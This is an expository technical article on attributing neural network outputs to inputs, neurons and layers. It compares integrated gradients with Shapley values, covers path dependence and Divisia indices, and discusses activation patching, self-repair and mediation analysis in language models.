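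The two methods agree when each input appears in a product only to the first power, because both then divide the product equally among its inputs. For the earlier product of *a* and *b*, the straight line and the average over the two orders both give 5 and 5. A single integral also gave exact Shapley values for rollout because each layer's matrix appears once in the product.

Integrated gradients and the Shapley value can also disagree when a function has a kink. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(*x₁*, *x₂*) as the inputs go from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Along the straight line between these points, *x₁* is always the smaller input, so integrated gradients gives it all the credit, whereas the Shapley value gives each input half. They concede that preferring one result over the other is "somewhat subjective".

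### When every path agrees

All paths give the same shares exactly when the function is a sum of one-variable functions:

$$F(x)=c+f_1(x_1)+\dots+f_n(x_n).$$

If the model is a sum of functions *fᵢ(xᵢ)*, each of a single input, the partial derivative for input *i* depends only on *xᵢ*. Its integral is therefore *fᵢ(xᵢ)* − *fᵢ(x′ᵢ)*, however the other inputs change along the path.

For the other direction, consider two inputs and two paths with the same ends. Green's theorem, a standard result of calculus, gives the difference in the share of *x₁* between the upper path and the lower path as

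$$\iint \frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial x_1\,\partial x_2}\,dx_1\,dx_2,$$

taken over the area between them. The mixed derivative measures how much a small change in one input alters the effect of the other, so it is the interaction on a very small scale. If the integral is zero for every pair of paths, the mixed derivative must be zero everywhere, and *F* is then a sum of one-variable functions. With more inputs, the same argument applies to every pair. Pairs are enough here, unlike in the example with three layers, because this test looks at every point and not only at combinations next to the baseline.

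In the worked function, the mixed derivative is 2*x₂*, which integrates to 1/3 over the lower triangle of the unit square and 2/3 over the upper one. The share of *x₁* rises by these amounts, from 0 to 1/3 when the path moves from the bottom edge to the diagonal, and from 1/3 to 1 when it moves from the diagonal to the top edge. For the simpler function *x₁x₂*, Lerma and Lucas point out that the share of *x₁* is the area under the path and the share of *x₂* is the area above it.

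### The Divisia index

Economists have used line integrals like these since the 1920s, when François Divisia proposed a way to split a change in spending into a part due to prices and a part due to quantities. If total spending is *V* = *p₁q₁* + … + *pₙqₙ*, and *sᵢ* is the proportion spent on good *i*, then over a short time

$$d\ln V=\sum_i s_i\,d\ln p_i+\sum_i s_i\,d\ln q_i.$$

Integrating the first and second sums over time gives the logarithms of the Divisia price and quantity indices, respectively. Together they form a path attribution of ln *V*, grouped into prices and quantities. The path is the economy's actual history, so nobody has to choose one, although statisticians usually observe it only at intervals.

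The history can still affect the result. Suppose two goods start with a price and a quantity of 1. Good 2 becomes almost free, so nearly all spending goes on good 1. The quantity of good 1 then doubles, and the quantity index about doubles too. Next, good 2 returns to its old price and good 1 becomes almost free. The quantity of good 1 falls back to 1, but the index barely moves because hardly any spending goes on that good. When the price of good 1 recovers, all prices and quantities are back where they started, but the quantity index is still about 2 and the price index is about one half.

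In 1973 Charles Hulten set out conditions under which the history doesn't matter. There must be an aggregate *Q(q)*, such as total output or consumption, that doubles when every quantity doubles, and prices must be proportional to its partial derivatives. Spending on good *i* is then proportional to *qᵢ* ∂*Q*/∂*qᵢ*, and because of the doubling property these terms sum to *Q*. It follows that

$$s_i=\frac{q_i}{Q}\frac{\partial Q}{\partial q_i}=\frac{\partial \ln Q}{\partial \ln q_i},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \sum_i s_i\,d\ln q_i=d\ln Q.$$

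The integral depends only on where *Q* starts and ends. The example above does not meet the conditions because its prices change while the quantities stay the same.

Under Hulten's conditions, the total for all goods does not depend on the path, but the part due to each good still can. The separate integrals of *sᵢ d* ln *qᵢ* depend on the path unless ln *Q* has no interactions, meaning that it is a sum of one-variable functions. This holds, for example, when people always spend the same proportion of their money on each good. In a neural network, the output *F* is a known function of the input, so the total change in *F* is the same along every path between two inputs, and only its division can depend on the path.

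Consumer surplus, a measure of what buyers gain from lower prices, can also depend on which price changes first. *Welfare, Indices, and Aggregates*, a set of lecture notes, calls this "rather embarrassing" and explains that the order matters unless each good's demand responds to the other's price in the same way.

Balk (2005), in *Divisia price and quantity indices*, finds that every index comparing two periods is a line integral along some curve, so choosing an index formula means choosing a path. For example, with a product of two factors, the Montgomery decomposition that de Boer prefers attributes change along the path where each factor grows at a steady percentage rate. The straight-line path instead gives the average over orders, which is why the two methods gave different shares when *b* tripled.

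### Is the straight line the only choice?

Sundararajan and colleagues argue for the straight line in two steps. First, only path attributions meet four requirements: the shares must add up to the change in *F*, be linear in *F*, give nothing to an input that *F* ignores, and depend only on the function, not on how the network computes it. Second, the straight line is the only single path that preserves symmetry, so that two interchangeable inputs with equal values get equal shares. They acknowledge that the Shapley value also meets all these requirements, because it averages over several paths.

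The first step relies on a theorem by Eric Friedman about sharing the cost of a project among its users. In that setting, more demand never lowers the total cost and nobody pays a negative share. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, point out that neither condition holds for neural networks, whose output can fall as an input rises. Friedman's theorem covers only monotone paths, on which no input reverses direction, but attribution in a network can also use non-monotone paths.

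Such a path can give an input a negative share of an output that the input can only increase. In the worked function, this happens to *x₁* if the inputs go once around the unit square, starting with *x₁*, and then move to their final values in the order *x₁*, *x₂*. The shares are −1 for *x₁* and 2 for *x₂*. They add up to the total change in the output, and the path meets all four requirements.

Lundstrom and colleagues repair the theorem by adding a fifth requirement, that no share may be negative if the output never falls on the way from the baseline to the input. For smooth functions, the methods that meet all five requirements are then exactly the averages over monotone paths. They extend the result to networks with kinks, under conditions on where the paths meet the kinks. The repaired theorem is correct, but it doesn't resolve the problem of order, because the methods it allows include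 the straight line, every one-at-a-time order and the Shapley value.

The second step also has a gap. Symmetry restricts the path only when two inputs start at the same value and end at the same value. Lerma and Lucas construct a rule that uses a straight line in those cases and a curve otherwise. They call their example artificial and see no reason to give up straight lines for it, but a practical method does something similar. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) uses the model's gradients to choose the path, in order to reduce noise, and includes a proof that symmetric inputs with equal values move together. Because its path depends on the model, the shares are no longer guaranteed to be linear in *F*.

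Lundstrom and Razaviyayn supply four sets of requirements that do single out integrated gradients:

| Requirements | What the distinctive one means |
|---|---|
| a single monotone path, symmetry, scale invariance | shares don't change when a unit changes from Fahrenheit to Celsius |
| adding up, linearity, scale invariance, no unjustified negative shares, proportionality | if only the sum of the inputs matters, shares are proportional to the inputs |
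| adding up, linearity, nothing for ignored inputs, symmetric monotonicity | an input with a larger derivative everywhere gets at least as large a share per unit moved |
| division by exponents, continuity | smooth functions inherit the rule for products of powers |

Each set of axioms contains at least one that the Shapley value violates. Suppose, for example, that the output is (*x₁* + *x₂*)³ and the inputs go from 0 to 1 and 2. Proportionality requires shares of 9 and 18, but the Shapley values are 10 and 17. Proportionality makes sense if the inputs are dollars in a common fund. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn acknowledge that it looks less natural in machine learning, where one input may be an age and another an income. They also think it unlikely that a single method is best for every purpose. That seems right, since anyone who wants shares to stay the same under every change of scale, including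 squares and logarithms, has to reject integrated gradients.

### What a share cannot tell

The shares given by both the straight line and the Shapley value describe the output's difference from the baseline, but they don't reliably show how the output changes near the input, which is a more serious limit. Suppose the output is 3*x* − 2*x*², the baseline is 0 and the input is 1. With only one input, there is no order to choose, and its share is the whole difference, 1. But the slope at *x* = 1 is −1, so raising *x* further would lower the output.

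Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a formal version of this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, under three assumptions. First, the shares add up, and when *F* is a sum of one-variable functions, each input's share depends only on its own function. Second, the input can vary continuously within some distance of its actual value, and the baseline lies at least partly beyond that distance. Third, the possible models are varied enough to combine any behavior of interest near the input with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size usually satisfy this third assumption.

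Now suppose someone wants to distinguish two kinds of behavior near the input, such as rising and falling, from the input's shares alone. Sensitivity and specificity are the probabilities of recognizing each kind correctly, for the least favorable model of that kind. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin toss achieves equality. For any local behavior and any number, the proof constructs a model with that behavior near the input and that number as its share. Two models that behave in opposite ways near the input can therefore have the same share.

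The theorem rules out a common way of reading attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. The values alone don't justify that conclusion. The theorem doesn't rule out other methods. The ordinary gradient shows how the output responds to small enough changes, and running the model on many altered inputs shows how it responds to larger ones. If the output cannot change faster than a known rate, about 20,000 runs can show whether a model responds to a 5% change in any of ten pixels, with more than a 90% chance of detecting a response and no false positives.

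The theorem concerns the least favorable models, so trained networks could still be easier to interpret. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, performed close to random guessing in almost all cases. Gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

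Integrated gradients satisfies both requirements in the theorem, but the inference people draw from the result fails. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* is therefore too broad in describing the theorem as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that requirements for ranking features can conflict. When features are strongly correlated, training can produce equally good models that rank them differently, so no single ranking can be faithful to the models, stable across them and complete. A researcher who studies one trained network with fixed weights doesn't have this problem but still has to choose a path.

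### Paths and baselines in practice

One argument for the straight line is that it stays closer to the inputs the model was trained on. The midpoint between a black image and a photograph is a dim photograph, while a path that changes one pixel at a time passes through images in which some pixels are black and others have their original brightness. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that such mixtures could distort Shapley values. The argument is weaker for text, because a point between a blank vector and a word's vector usually corresponds to no word.

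Ward and colleagues tested the argument with two strongly correlated features. They trained a classifier based on decision trees on 600 points and attributed its predictions for points along the line where the data lay. The Shapley value and the straight-line method both gave the features nearly equal credit. The researchers then added 200 training points spread evenly over the whole area, so that the training data also covered the region away from the line. The Shapley value now gave one feature up to six times as much credit as the other, while the straight-line shares changed much less. Neither answer is wrong, but the Shapley value reflects how the model handles unusual combinations of features, which may or may not be what someone wants to know.

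The baseline affects the shares as much as the path does. The formula multiplies by *xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*, so with a black baseline every black pixel gets a share of zero, even when the black pixels make up the object in the picture, such as a blackbird. Lundstrom and colleagues list several remedies, such as averaging over a black and a white baseline or using training images as baselines. The averaged shares add up to the model's output for the input minus its average output for the baselines. In the tests by Bilodeau and colleagues, setting every feature to its minimum generally worked better than setting it to zero, but nobody could have known this in advance.

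Recent work recommends reporting these choices. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a 2026 survey, lists the path and the baseline among five choices that define an attribution, and proposes a ten-item checklist for studies that use one. It covers paths that adapt to the model, paths that gradually sharpen a blurred image and paths defined by a generative model. It also cites a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Reporting the path won't make such methods agree, but it lets readers see whether they were measuring the same thing.

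### From inputs to hidden layers

So far the shares belong to inputs. To attribute the output to neurons inside the network, write *F(x)* = *G(H(x))*, where *H* computes the activations of one hidden layer and *G* is the rest of the network. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, define the conductance of neuron *j* as the part of integrated gradients that passes through it:

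$$\sum_i \Delta_i\int_0^1 \frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{\partial G}{\partial h_j}\,dt=\int_0^1 \frac{dh_j}{dt}\,\frac{\partial G}{\partial h_j}\,dt.$$

Here *hⱼ* is the activation of neuron *j*, and *Δᵢ* is how far input *i* moves from its baseline. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018) gives the right-hand side. This expression makes conductance much easier to compute, because a program only has to multiply each gradient by the change in the neuron's activation. It also shows that conductance is a path attribution in the hidden layer.

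The conductances of all the neurons in any layer therefore add up to *F(x)* − *F(x′)*. In a transformer, a complete layer in this sense is the residual stream at one depth and all positions, since information could otherwise bypass it. The total after layer 3 is the same as the total after layer 9, so it can't show which layer matters more. Adding the totals for 12 layers gives 12 times the actual difference, as it does with attention flow.

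Scoring only what each layer writes to the stream doesn't solve the problem. If layer A writes 2*x* and layer B writes *x* plus 1.5 times A's output, then at *x* = 1, A writes 2 and B writes 4, as before. Each unit that A writes adds 1 to the output directly and 1.5 through B, so A's conductance is 2 × 2.5 = 5. B's is 4. The two conductances sum to 9 instead of 6 because both include the 3 that A contributes through B. They equal the layers' last-in effects from the first example.

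### The path bends between layers

A straight line in the input usually becomes a curve in a hidden layer. In the worked function, suppose a hidden layer computes *h₁* = *x₁* and *h₂* = *x₂*², and the rest of the network multiplies them. As the inputs move along (*t*, *t*), the hidden activations move along (*t*, *t*²). The conductances are

$$\int_0^1 t^2\,dt=\tfrac13\quad\text{and}\quad\int_0^1 t\cdot 2t\,dt=\tfrac23.$$

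A researcher who instead draws a straight line between the same two end points in the hidden layer gets 1/2 and 1/2. The two calculations differ only in the layer in which the path is straight. A path stays straight from one layer to the next only in special cases, such as when the layer is linear.

The curve may also double back, because an activation can rise and then fall as the input moves steadily. The repaired theorems about monotone paths then don't apply. Lundstrom and colleagues take this as a reason to study non-monotone paths instead of excluding them.

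Conductance finds neurons that affect a network's predictions. Dhamdhere and colleagues applied it to an image network with 5,484 filters, groups of neurons that detect the same pattern in different parts of an image. For each of 100 images, they removed filters one at a time, starting with the highest conductance, until the predicted label changed. This took 3.7 filters on average and never more than 16. Removing the top ten filters ranked by an earlier measure changed the label for only five images.

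The simple product of a filter's activation and its gradient predicts the effect of removing a single filter better than conductance does, with a correlation of 0.92 compared with 0.79. Dhamdhere and colleagues regard this test as biased towards the simple product, since removing one filter is close to measuring a gradient. That is fair, and removing one filter also measures its last-in effect, which conductance was not designed to estimate. Conductance did better when they chose five filters to tell classes of images apart, leading to 69% accuracy compared with 57% for the simple product.

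Attributions that add up to the correct total for a layer also don't necessarily give good predictions of the effect of changing a group of its neurons. Shrikumar and colleagues reset a tenth of the neurons in a layer of a digit-recognition network to their baseline activations. The sum of those neurons' conductances predicted the change in output no better than the gradient multiplied by the change in activation, although only the conductances add up to the correct total.

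Redundancy complicates such tests because a model may not need neurons that have a large share of the attribution. Lundstrom and colleagues took a picture of two traffic lights and removed the 1% of neurons in one layer that contributed most to the attribution for the light on the right. The model's confidence rose slightly, from 0.981 to 0.996, and the attribution moved to the light on the left.

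### Turning up all the layers together

To divide the output among layers without counting anything twice, a researcher can give each layer a strength from 0 (off) to 1 (on) and apply integrated gradients to the strengths. With A at strength *a* and B at *b*, the output in the example is 2*a* + *b*(1 + 3*a*). Raising both strengths from 0 to 1 at the same rate gives A 3.5 and B 2.5. These equal the Shapley values because the only interaction is the product term 3*ab*.

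Real layers interact in more complicated ways. Suppose two layers contribute 2 and 1 to a later neuron that outputs only the amount by which its input exceeds 2. Neither layer has any effect alone, and together they produce 1, so the Shapley value gives each of them 1/2. When the dials move together, the neuron outputs 0 until both reach 2/3. After that, the first layer raises the output twice as fast as the second, so integrated gradients gives them 2/3 and 1/3.

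Integrated gradients along a straight path takes far less computation than the Shapley value, which averages over every order, because one gradient calculation covers all the layers at once. Both methods rely on artificial states that don't occur in an ordinary forward pass. The Shapley value uses networks with some layers missing, while the straight path uses networks with every layer running at partial strength.

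## Removing and restoring layers in a running model

Activation patching is the standard way to test which parts of a language model matter for an answer. It replaces a component's entire output with the output that component produced in another run of the model. Researchers can patch in two directions, which can give opposite results because one measures a component's first-in effect and the other its last-in effect.

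### Restoring and corrupting

*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for non-experts, gives an example. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher runs the model on both prompts and saves its activations. In a third run, the model reads the Colosseum prompt, but the researcher replaces the activation at one layer and position with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", the Eiffel Tower activation was enough to cause the shift.

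The Eiffel Tower prompt is the clean prompt, and the Colosseum prompt is the corrupted one. The third run is a corrupted run with one component restored. The opposite experiment is a clean run with one component corrupted. In both, the change affects the layers above it.

Write *Y(p, q)* for the output, such as the logit of "Paris" minus that of "Rome", when the component has its value from prompt *q* and everything that bypasses it comes from prompt *p*. With 1 for the clean prompt and 0 for the corrupted one, the two effects are

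$$\text{restoring: } Y(0,1)-Y(0,0),\qquad \text{corrupting: } Y(1,1)-Y(1,0).$$

The two factors here are the component and its bypass, which always exists in a transformer because the residual stream carries information around every component. Restoring a component measures its effect while the bypass is still corrupted, which is the first-in effect. Corrupting it measures its effect when the bypass is already clean, which is the last-in effect. Fortin and colleagues recommend this last-in effect for studying a single cause of wage inequality. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the two effects differ by exactly the interaction between the component and its bypass.

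### Either layer suffices, or both are needed

Suppose changing from the corrupted to the clean prompt raises a model's output from 0 to 1, and two layers account for the whole increase, though neither uses the other's output. In one such model, a clean output from either layer is enough to make the model's output 1. In another, the model's output is 1 only if both layers have their clean outputs.

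| Network | Restoring A, B | Corrupting A, B | Shapley value of A, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| either layer suffices | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | ½, ½ |
| both layers are needed | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | ½, ½ |

In both directions, the layers' effects sum to 2 or 0 instead of the total of 1. The Shapley values, which average the two patching results, do sum to 1, but they are the same for both networks. The separate results are therefore more useful for telling whether the layers are substitutes or partners.

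Stefan Heimersheim and Neel Nanda described these cases in transformers as OR and AND circuits. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, applies the same distinction in its advice to corrupt components to find those that must be intact, and to restore them to find those that can change the result alone. This advice works for one component at a time, whereas the first network can lose either layer but not both.

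An unchanged output after restoring a layer is also easy to misread. In the second network, restoring A changes nothing even though A holds half of what the model needs. *PatchLens* takes an unchanged output to mean that the relevant information lies elsewhere, which would be wrong in this case.

### How much the two directions disagree

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both effects for every attention head in several language models and compared the rankings. The table shows the rank correlation for GPT-2 small.

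| Task | Difference between the prompts | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | one word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| Choosing the right name | the two names change places | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | one gendered word changes | 0.603 |
| Completing a later year | larger change | 0.513 |
| Choosing the right name | no name occurs twice | 0.509 |

On the last two tasks the correlation is even lower in larger models, down to 0.15 for names in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for years in GPT-2 XL. The directions agree best when the prompts are very similar, because small changes allow less interaction. But similar prompts can hide part of the mechanism. When the names only swap places, both prompts contain a repeated name, so patching can't reveal the heads that detect the repetition.

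In the version without a repeated name, restoring and corrupting each miss a different part of the circuit. The head with the largest effect when restored (2.575) ranks twelfth when corrupted, with an effect of 0.294. Four backup heads rank between 4 and 12 when restored but between 15 and 128 when corrupted. Nine heads that help to detect the repeated name are all in the top 26 when corrupted, but only one of them is when restored. A single restored detector has no repetition to detect, because the rest of the model is still running on a prompt without one.

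A head's effect can even change sign. One backup head lowers the margin of the right name over the wrong one by 0.36 in the intact model, but raises it by 0.24 after the researchers corrupt the main name-writing heads. Three other heads that earlier work labeled backups contribute about the same amount whether or not the main heads are intact, so the label is misleading for them.

These figures compare only the first and last positions, and only for attention heads. A study of whole layers could report each layer's lowest and highest share over every order, as in the Dutch table. For 12 layers, this would take no more runs than computing exact Shapley values. It would show how often the ranking of layers stays the same when the order changes.

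### Self-repair

Removing an important layer often does little damage because later layers compensate. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as the beginning of a sentence about which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's attention or MLP output with its output on other prompts, and measured the logit of the token the model had originally predicted.

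"The Hydra Effect" compares two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the logit through the residual stream, with later layers held fixed. The total effect is how much the logit falls when the layer's output is replaced and later layers are allowed to respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. It was expected to be at least as large, because removing a layer should also harm any later layer that relies on it.

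Two responses to the removal explain the difference: a later attention layer often contributes more than before, and some late MLPs, which normally lower the favored token's logit, lower it less. These responses are strongest in the middle layers, where they restore about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23, a linear fit between the removed layer's direct effect and the compensation explains 92% of the variance. The compensation is nearly always partial, but it is large enough to make total effects a poor guide to what each layer does in the intact model. This model was trained without dropout, a method that randomly turns off parts of a network during training, so dropout can't be the cause.

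Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single attention heads on ordinary text instead of whole layers on factual prompts. Their main experiments used a million tokens of training data and several families of models. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, but replacing its output lowers the logit by only 0.2, they count the difference of 0.3 as self-repair. They found self-repair in many later layers, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct contribution, so the model did better without the head.

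Part of the repair comes from layer norm. Removing a head usually shrinks the residual stream, so the final layer norm amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough indication. The effect also depends on the baseline, which is the output inserted in place of the head's own. For one head, on the tokens where it mattered most, the stream shrank 91% of the time when they inserted the head's output from unrelated text, and every time when they inserted zeros.

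A few MLP neurons account for much of the remaining repair. Suppose a head adds *x* to a logit and a later neuron responds by adding −0.7*x*. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3*x*. The two conventions for assigning credit differ here too. Crediting each component for what it wrote to the residual stream gives the head *x* and the neuron −0.7*x*, while crediting the source gives the head 0.3*x* and the neuron nothing.

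Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is too noisy to have a single explanation. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that it has one. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the preference for the right verdict. Ahmad and colleagues moved these neurons in steps from their normal values to their values for a matching statement with the opposite answer, and measured how much other components contributed at each step.

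For 68 of the 81 components, the contribution changed steadily along a sloping line. A backup that switches on only when needed would contribute nothing at first and then suddenly start to help. Lines fitted at three settings predicted the contributions at two settings in between, with *R²* between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. Most of these components (52 of the 68) were what Ahmad and colleagues call counterweights, which already oppose the core neurons in the intact model and oppose them less as the core signal weakens.

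If this is right, self-repair is ordinary interaction, not a special reaction to damage. A counterweight's measured contribution depends on whether the researcher has already changed the core, so it is order-dependent. It also depends on how much the core's output has changed, so replacing that output with zero, an average or a value from another prompt can give different amounts of repair.

The evidence comes mostly from one true-or-false task, but seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test in GPT-2 small's name circuit followed the same rule. Layer norm explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, far less than in the earlier study. The two studies' tasks and measures differ too much to tell which figure is more typical.

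### Letting later layers respond

A researcher who removes a layer also has to decide what happens to the layers above it. In the first example, removing layer A lowers the output by 5 if B's output is allowed to change, but only by 2 if the researcher holds B's output at 4. The 5 is A's total effect, the 2 is its direct effect, and the remaining 3 is its indirect effect through B.

If a researcher changes one layer at a time and lets the later layers respond, the same effect can be counted many times. In a model with 12 layers that each pass on a signal from the layer below, with no bypass, corrupting any one layer lowers the output from 1 to 0, and restoring any one raises it from 0 to 1. The effects therefore add up to 12 in each case. If the researcher holds all the later layers fixed, only the last layer has any effect.

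*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several ways of removing layers, mainly in Qwen3-8B on mathematical and symbolic problems.

| Intervention | What happens | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| full ablation | the model skips the layer for both the prompt and its answer | the layer's whole influence on later layers |
| prompt-only ablation | the model skips the layer only while reading the prompt | influence on the answer through what the model stored about the prompt |
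| single-connection test | the researcher subtracts the layer's output from the input of one later layer and recomputes only that layer | direct influence on that later layer |

For each test, Zhang and colleagues divide the size of the change in a later layer's output by the output's original size. In the example, removing A changes B's output from 4 to 1, a disturbance of 3/4. The single-connection test gives the same result because there are only two layers. With a third layer between A and B, full ablation would also change what that layer sends to B, but the single-connection test would not.

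The middle layers caused the largest disturbances in all these tests, including a version of the single-connection test limited to the tokens of the answer. Later layers are sensitive to the middle layers' own outputs, so the result of full ablation is probably not due only to changes passed along through the layers in between. But these disturbances are not shares of the model's output. A later layer may change a lot in ways that don't affect the answer, and every test measures the removed layer with the others present, not alone.

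Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, ask the related question of whether the measured effect of one component still holds after another has changed. Answering it takes four runs. The researcher runs the model once with a later component's output replaced and once with it held at its clean value, both with the earlier component unchanged, and then repeats the two runs with the earlier component altered. Patching one component at a time gives only the first two runs, because the later component responds whenever the earlier one changes.

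Patching only one component at a time can leave much about a model undetermined. Suppose an analyst describes the model's output as a cubic formula in the outputs of two components, and the second component's output is a straight-line function of the first's. The formula has 10 coefficients, but patching one component at a time can determine only 7 independent combinations of them. With five components, the formula has 56 coefficients, and this method can determine only 16 independent combinations. Real models are less regular, and Kadu and colleagues found no completely invisible interaction in this class in the 185 runs they analyzed. Still, in 171 of those runs, the interaction they were looking for was over ten times easier to detect when they changed both components together.

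Kadu and colleagues ran the four-run test on one connection in GPT-2 small's name circuit. The earlier head helps the model avoid the repeated name, and the later head writes the right one. With the later head's output fixed, changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. A second test on 24 new prompts also found small changes. The result suggests that the earlier head works mainly by changing what the later head writes, rather than how much that output matters. They call the result exploratory because their comparison with other heads was inconclusive.

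### Direct and indirect effects

Mediation analysis is the statistical study of how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, or mediator. Let A be a layer, B a later layer that reads A's output, and C a final layer that reads both. Write *Y(a, B(a′))* for the output when A is on or off according to *a*, and B's output is what it would be if A were on or off according to *a′*. The total effect of A is *Y(1, B(1))* − *Y(0, B(0))*, and it splits in two ways:

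$$\begin{aligned}
&[Y(1,B(0))-Y(0,B(0))]+[Y(1,B(1))-Y(1,B(0))],\\
&[Y(1,B(1))-Y(0,B(1))]+[Y(0,B(1))-Y(0,B(0))].
\end{aligned}$$

Each line gives the direct effect first and the indirect effect second, the same split Huber and Solovyeva use for wages. Each part corresponds to an experiment.

| Part | Intervention |
|---|---|
| direct, first split | start with A off and turn it on, but hold B's output at its value without A |
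| indirect, first split | keep A on, but give B the output it has without A |
| direct, second split | start with A on and turn it off, but hold B's output at its value with A |
| indirect, second split | keep A off, but give B the output it has with A |

If C produces 1 only when it receives both A's signal and B's response, the first split gives a direct effect of 0 and an indirect effect of 1, while the second gives 1 and 0. The original example has no C, and its output is the sum of what A and B write, so both splits give a direct effect of 2 and an indirect effect of 3. This agreement doesn't determine how A and B should share the credit for the 3.

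In medicine, researchers can't observe most of these mixed states. For example, they can't give a patient a drug and see how the patient would fare if an intermediate illness had developed as it would have without the drug. In a neural network, a researcher can create these states by copying B's output from one run into another. The researcher can then measure the effects directly instead of estimating them, but must still choose between the two splits.

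More mediators make the choice harder. Deng, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Treatment Effects Through Intermediate-Event Pathways with Multi-State Data*, study a trial of the diabetes drug liraglutide in 9,340 patients. A patient could die directly, after a major cardiovascular event, after damage to small blood vessels, or after both in either order, which makes five routes. To measure one route's effect, Deng and colleagues change the risks along it from their values without the drug to their values with it. The result depends on whether the other risks are set to their values with or without the drug. Even with one intermediate illness, the effects of the two routes to death don't add up to the total effect, though an averaged version based on the Shapley value does.

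Their main finding is easier to interpret than any division of the total. Giving untreated patients the treated group's risk of a first cardiovascular event lowers the estimated number of deaths, while changing only the risks of death has no detectable effect. Each statement describes a specific intervention, with everything else held at a stated level.

In 2015, Rhian Daniel and colleagues analyzed the case of two mediators in sequence, where an effect has four routes: direct, through the first mediator only, through the second only, and through both. A researcher can switch these routes one at a time in 4! = 24 orders, which give up to 24 decompositions. Each further layer doubles the number of routes. In a 12-layer transformer, the first layer can reach the output by 2,048 routes, even without counting heads and MLPs separately. Dividing its full effect by route is impractical, but a researcher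 can still test what happens when one connection changes.

### Shapley values for compression

The Shapley value averages a layer's effect over all orders, so researchers don't have to choose between restoring and corrupting layers. Biewen's objection to such averages is weaker in engineering problems where many layers actually change together.

*All for 1-Bit* reduces a language model's main weights from 16 bits each to a strict average of 1 bit, giving more storage to the layers that are more sensitive to compression. To measure sensitivity, it samples orders in which to reduce the layers' capacity and averages how much each reduction harms the model's predictions, because compressing each layer alone would miss the way errors in one layer affect the next. It then divides each layer's storage among its parts using a second set of Shapley values.

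The compressed models run about 2.5 times as fast on average and need over 90% less memory. They also beat earlier 1-bit methods, several of which actually use 2.5 to 3.5 bits per weight once all the extra information is counted. These results reflect the whole method, including a new way of representing the weights, so they don't prove that Shapley values were the best way to set the budgets. But the average is appropriate for this use, because the engineer needs one number per layer and doesn't have to claim that it is the layer's true causal contribution.

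### One ranking for every size

In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) rank components without dividing the total among them. They want the top *k* components to preserve the model's answer as well as possible for every *k*. The sets nest like Russian dolls, since the top three always include the top two.

Each component *i* has a score *sᵢ*, which starts at zero. Each training step then has four parts:

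1. Choose a size *k* at random, along with a clean prompt and a second prompt that has a different answer.
2. Give each component a strength *αᵢ* = *σ*(*sᵢ* + *c*), where *σ* is an S-shaped function from 0 to 1 and *c* is the number that makes the strengths add up to *k*.
3. Run the model on the clean prompt, mixing each component's output with its output on the second prompt. The first has weight *αᵢ* and the second has weight 1 − *αᵢ*.
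4. Measure how well the model keeps its original answer, and use the gradient to adjust the scores.

For example, if three components have scores of 2, 0 and −2, their strengths are about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04 when *k* is 1, and 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29 when *k* is 2. Every strength rises with *k*, so one list of scores can be used for every *k*. During training the components run at partial strength, but the final test keeps the top *k* at full strength and replaces the rest.

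The first training step is closely related to integrated gradients. At the start all scores are equal, so every component has the same strength *t* = *k*/*N*, where *N* is the number of components. Choosing *k* at random therefore samples points along the path on which all layers turn up together. Arora and colleagues prove that, for many components and basic gradient descent, the average first step gives scores proportional to

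$$\int_0^1 6t(1-t)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial \alpha_i}\,dt$$

minus the average of this quantity over all components. Here *F* is the model's output as a function of the strengths, and the factor 6*t*(1 − *t*) gives the middle of the path more weight than the ends.

In the first example, the extra weight on the middle does not change the integral, which is again 3.5 for A and 2.5 for B. Subtracting the average leaves 0.5 and −0.5, so A ranks first. After the first step, the scores differ and the method no longer follows the straight path. It increasingly tests each component together with the others it has ranked highly.

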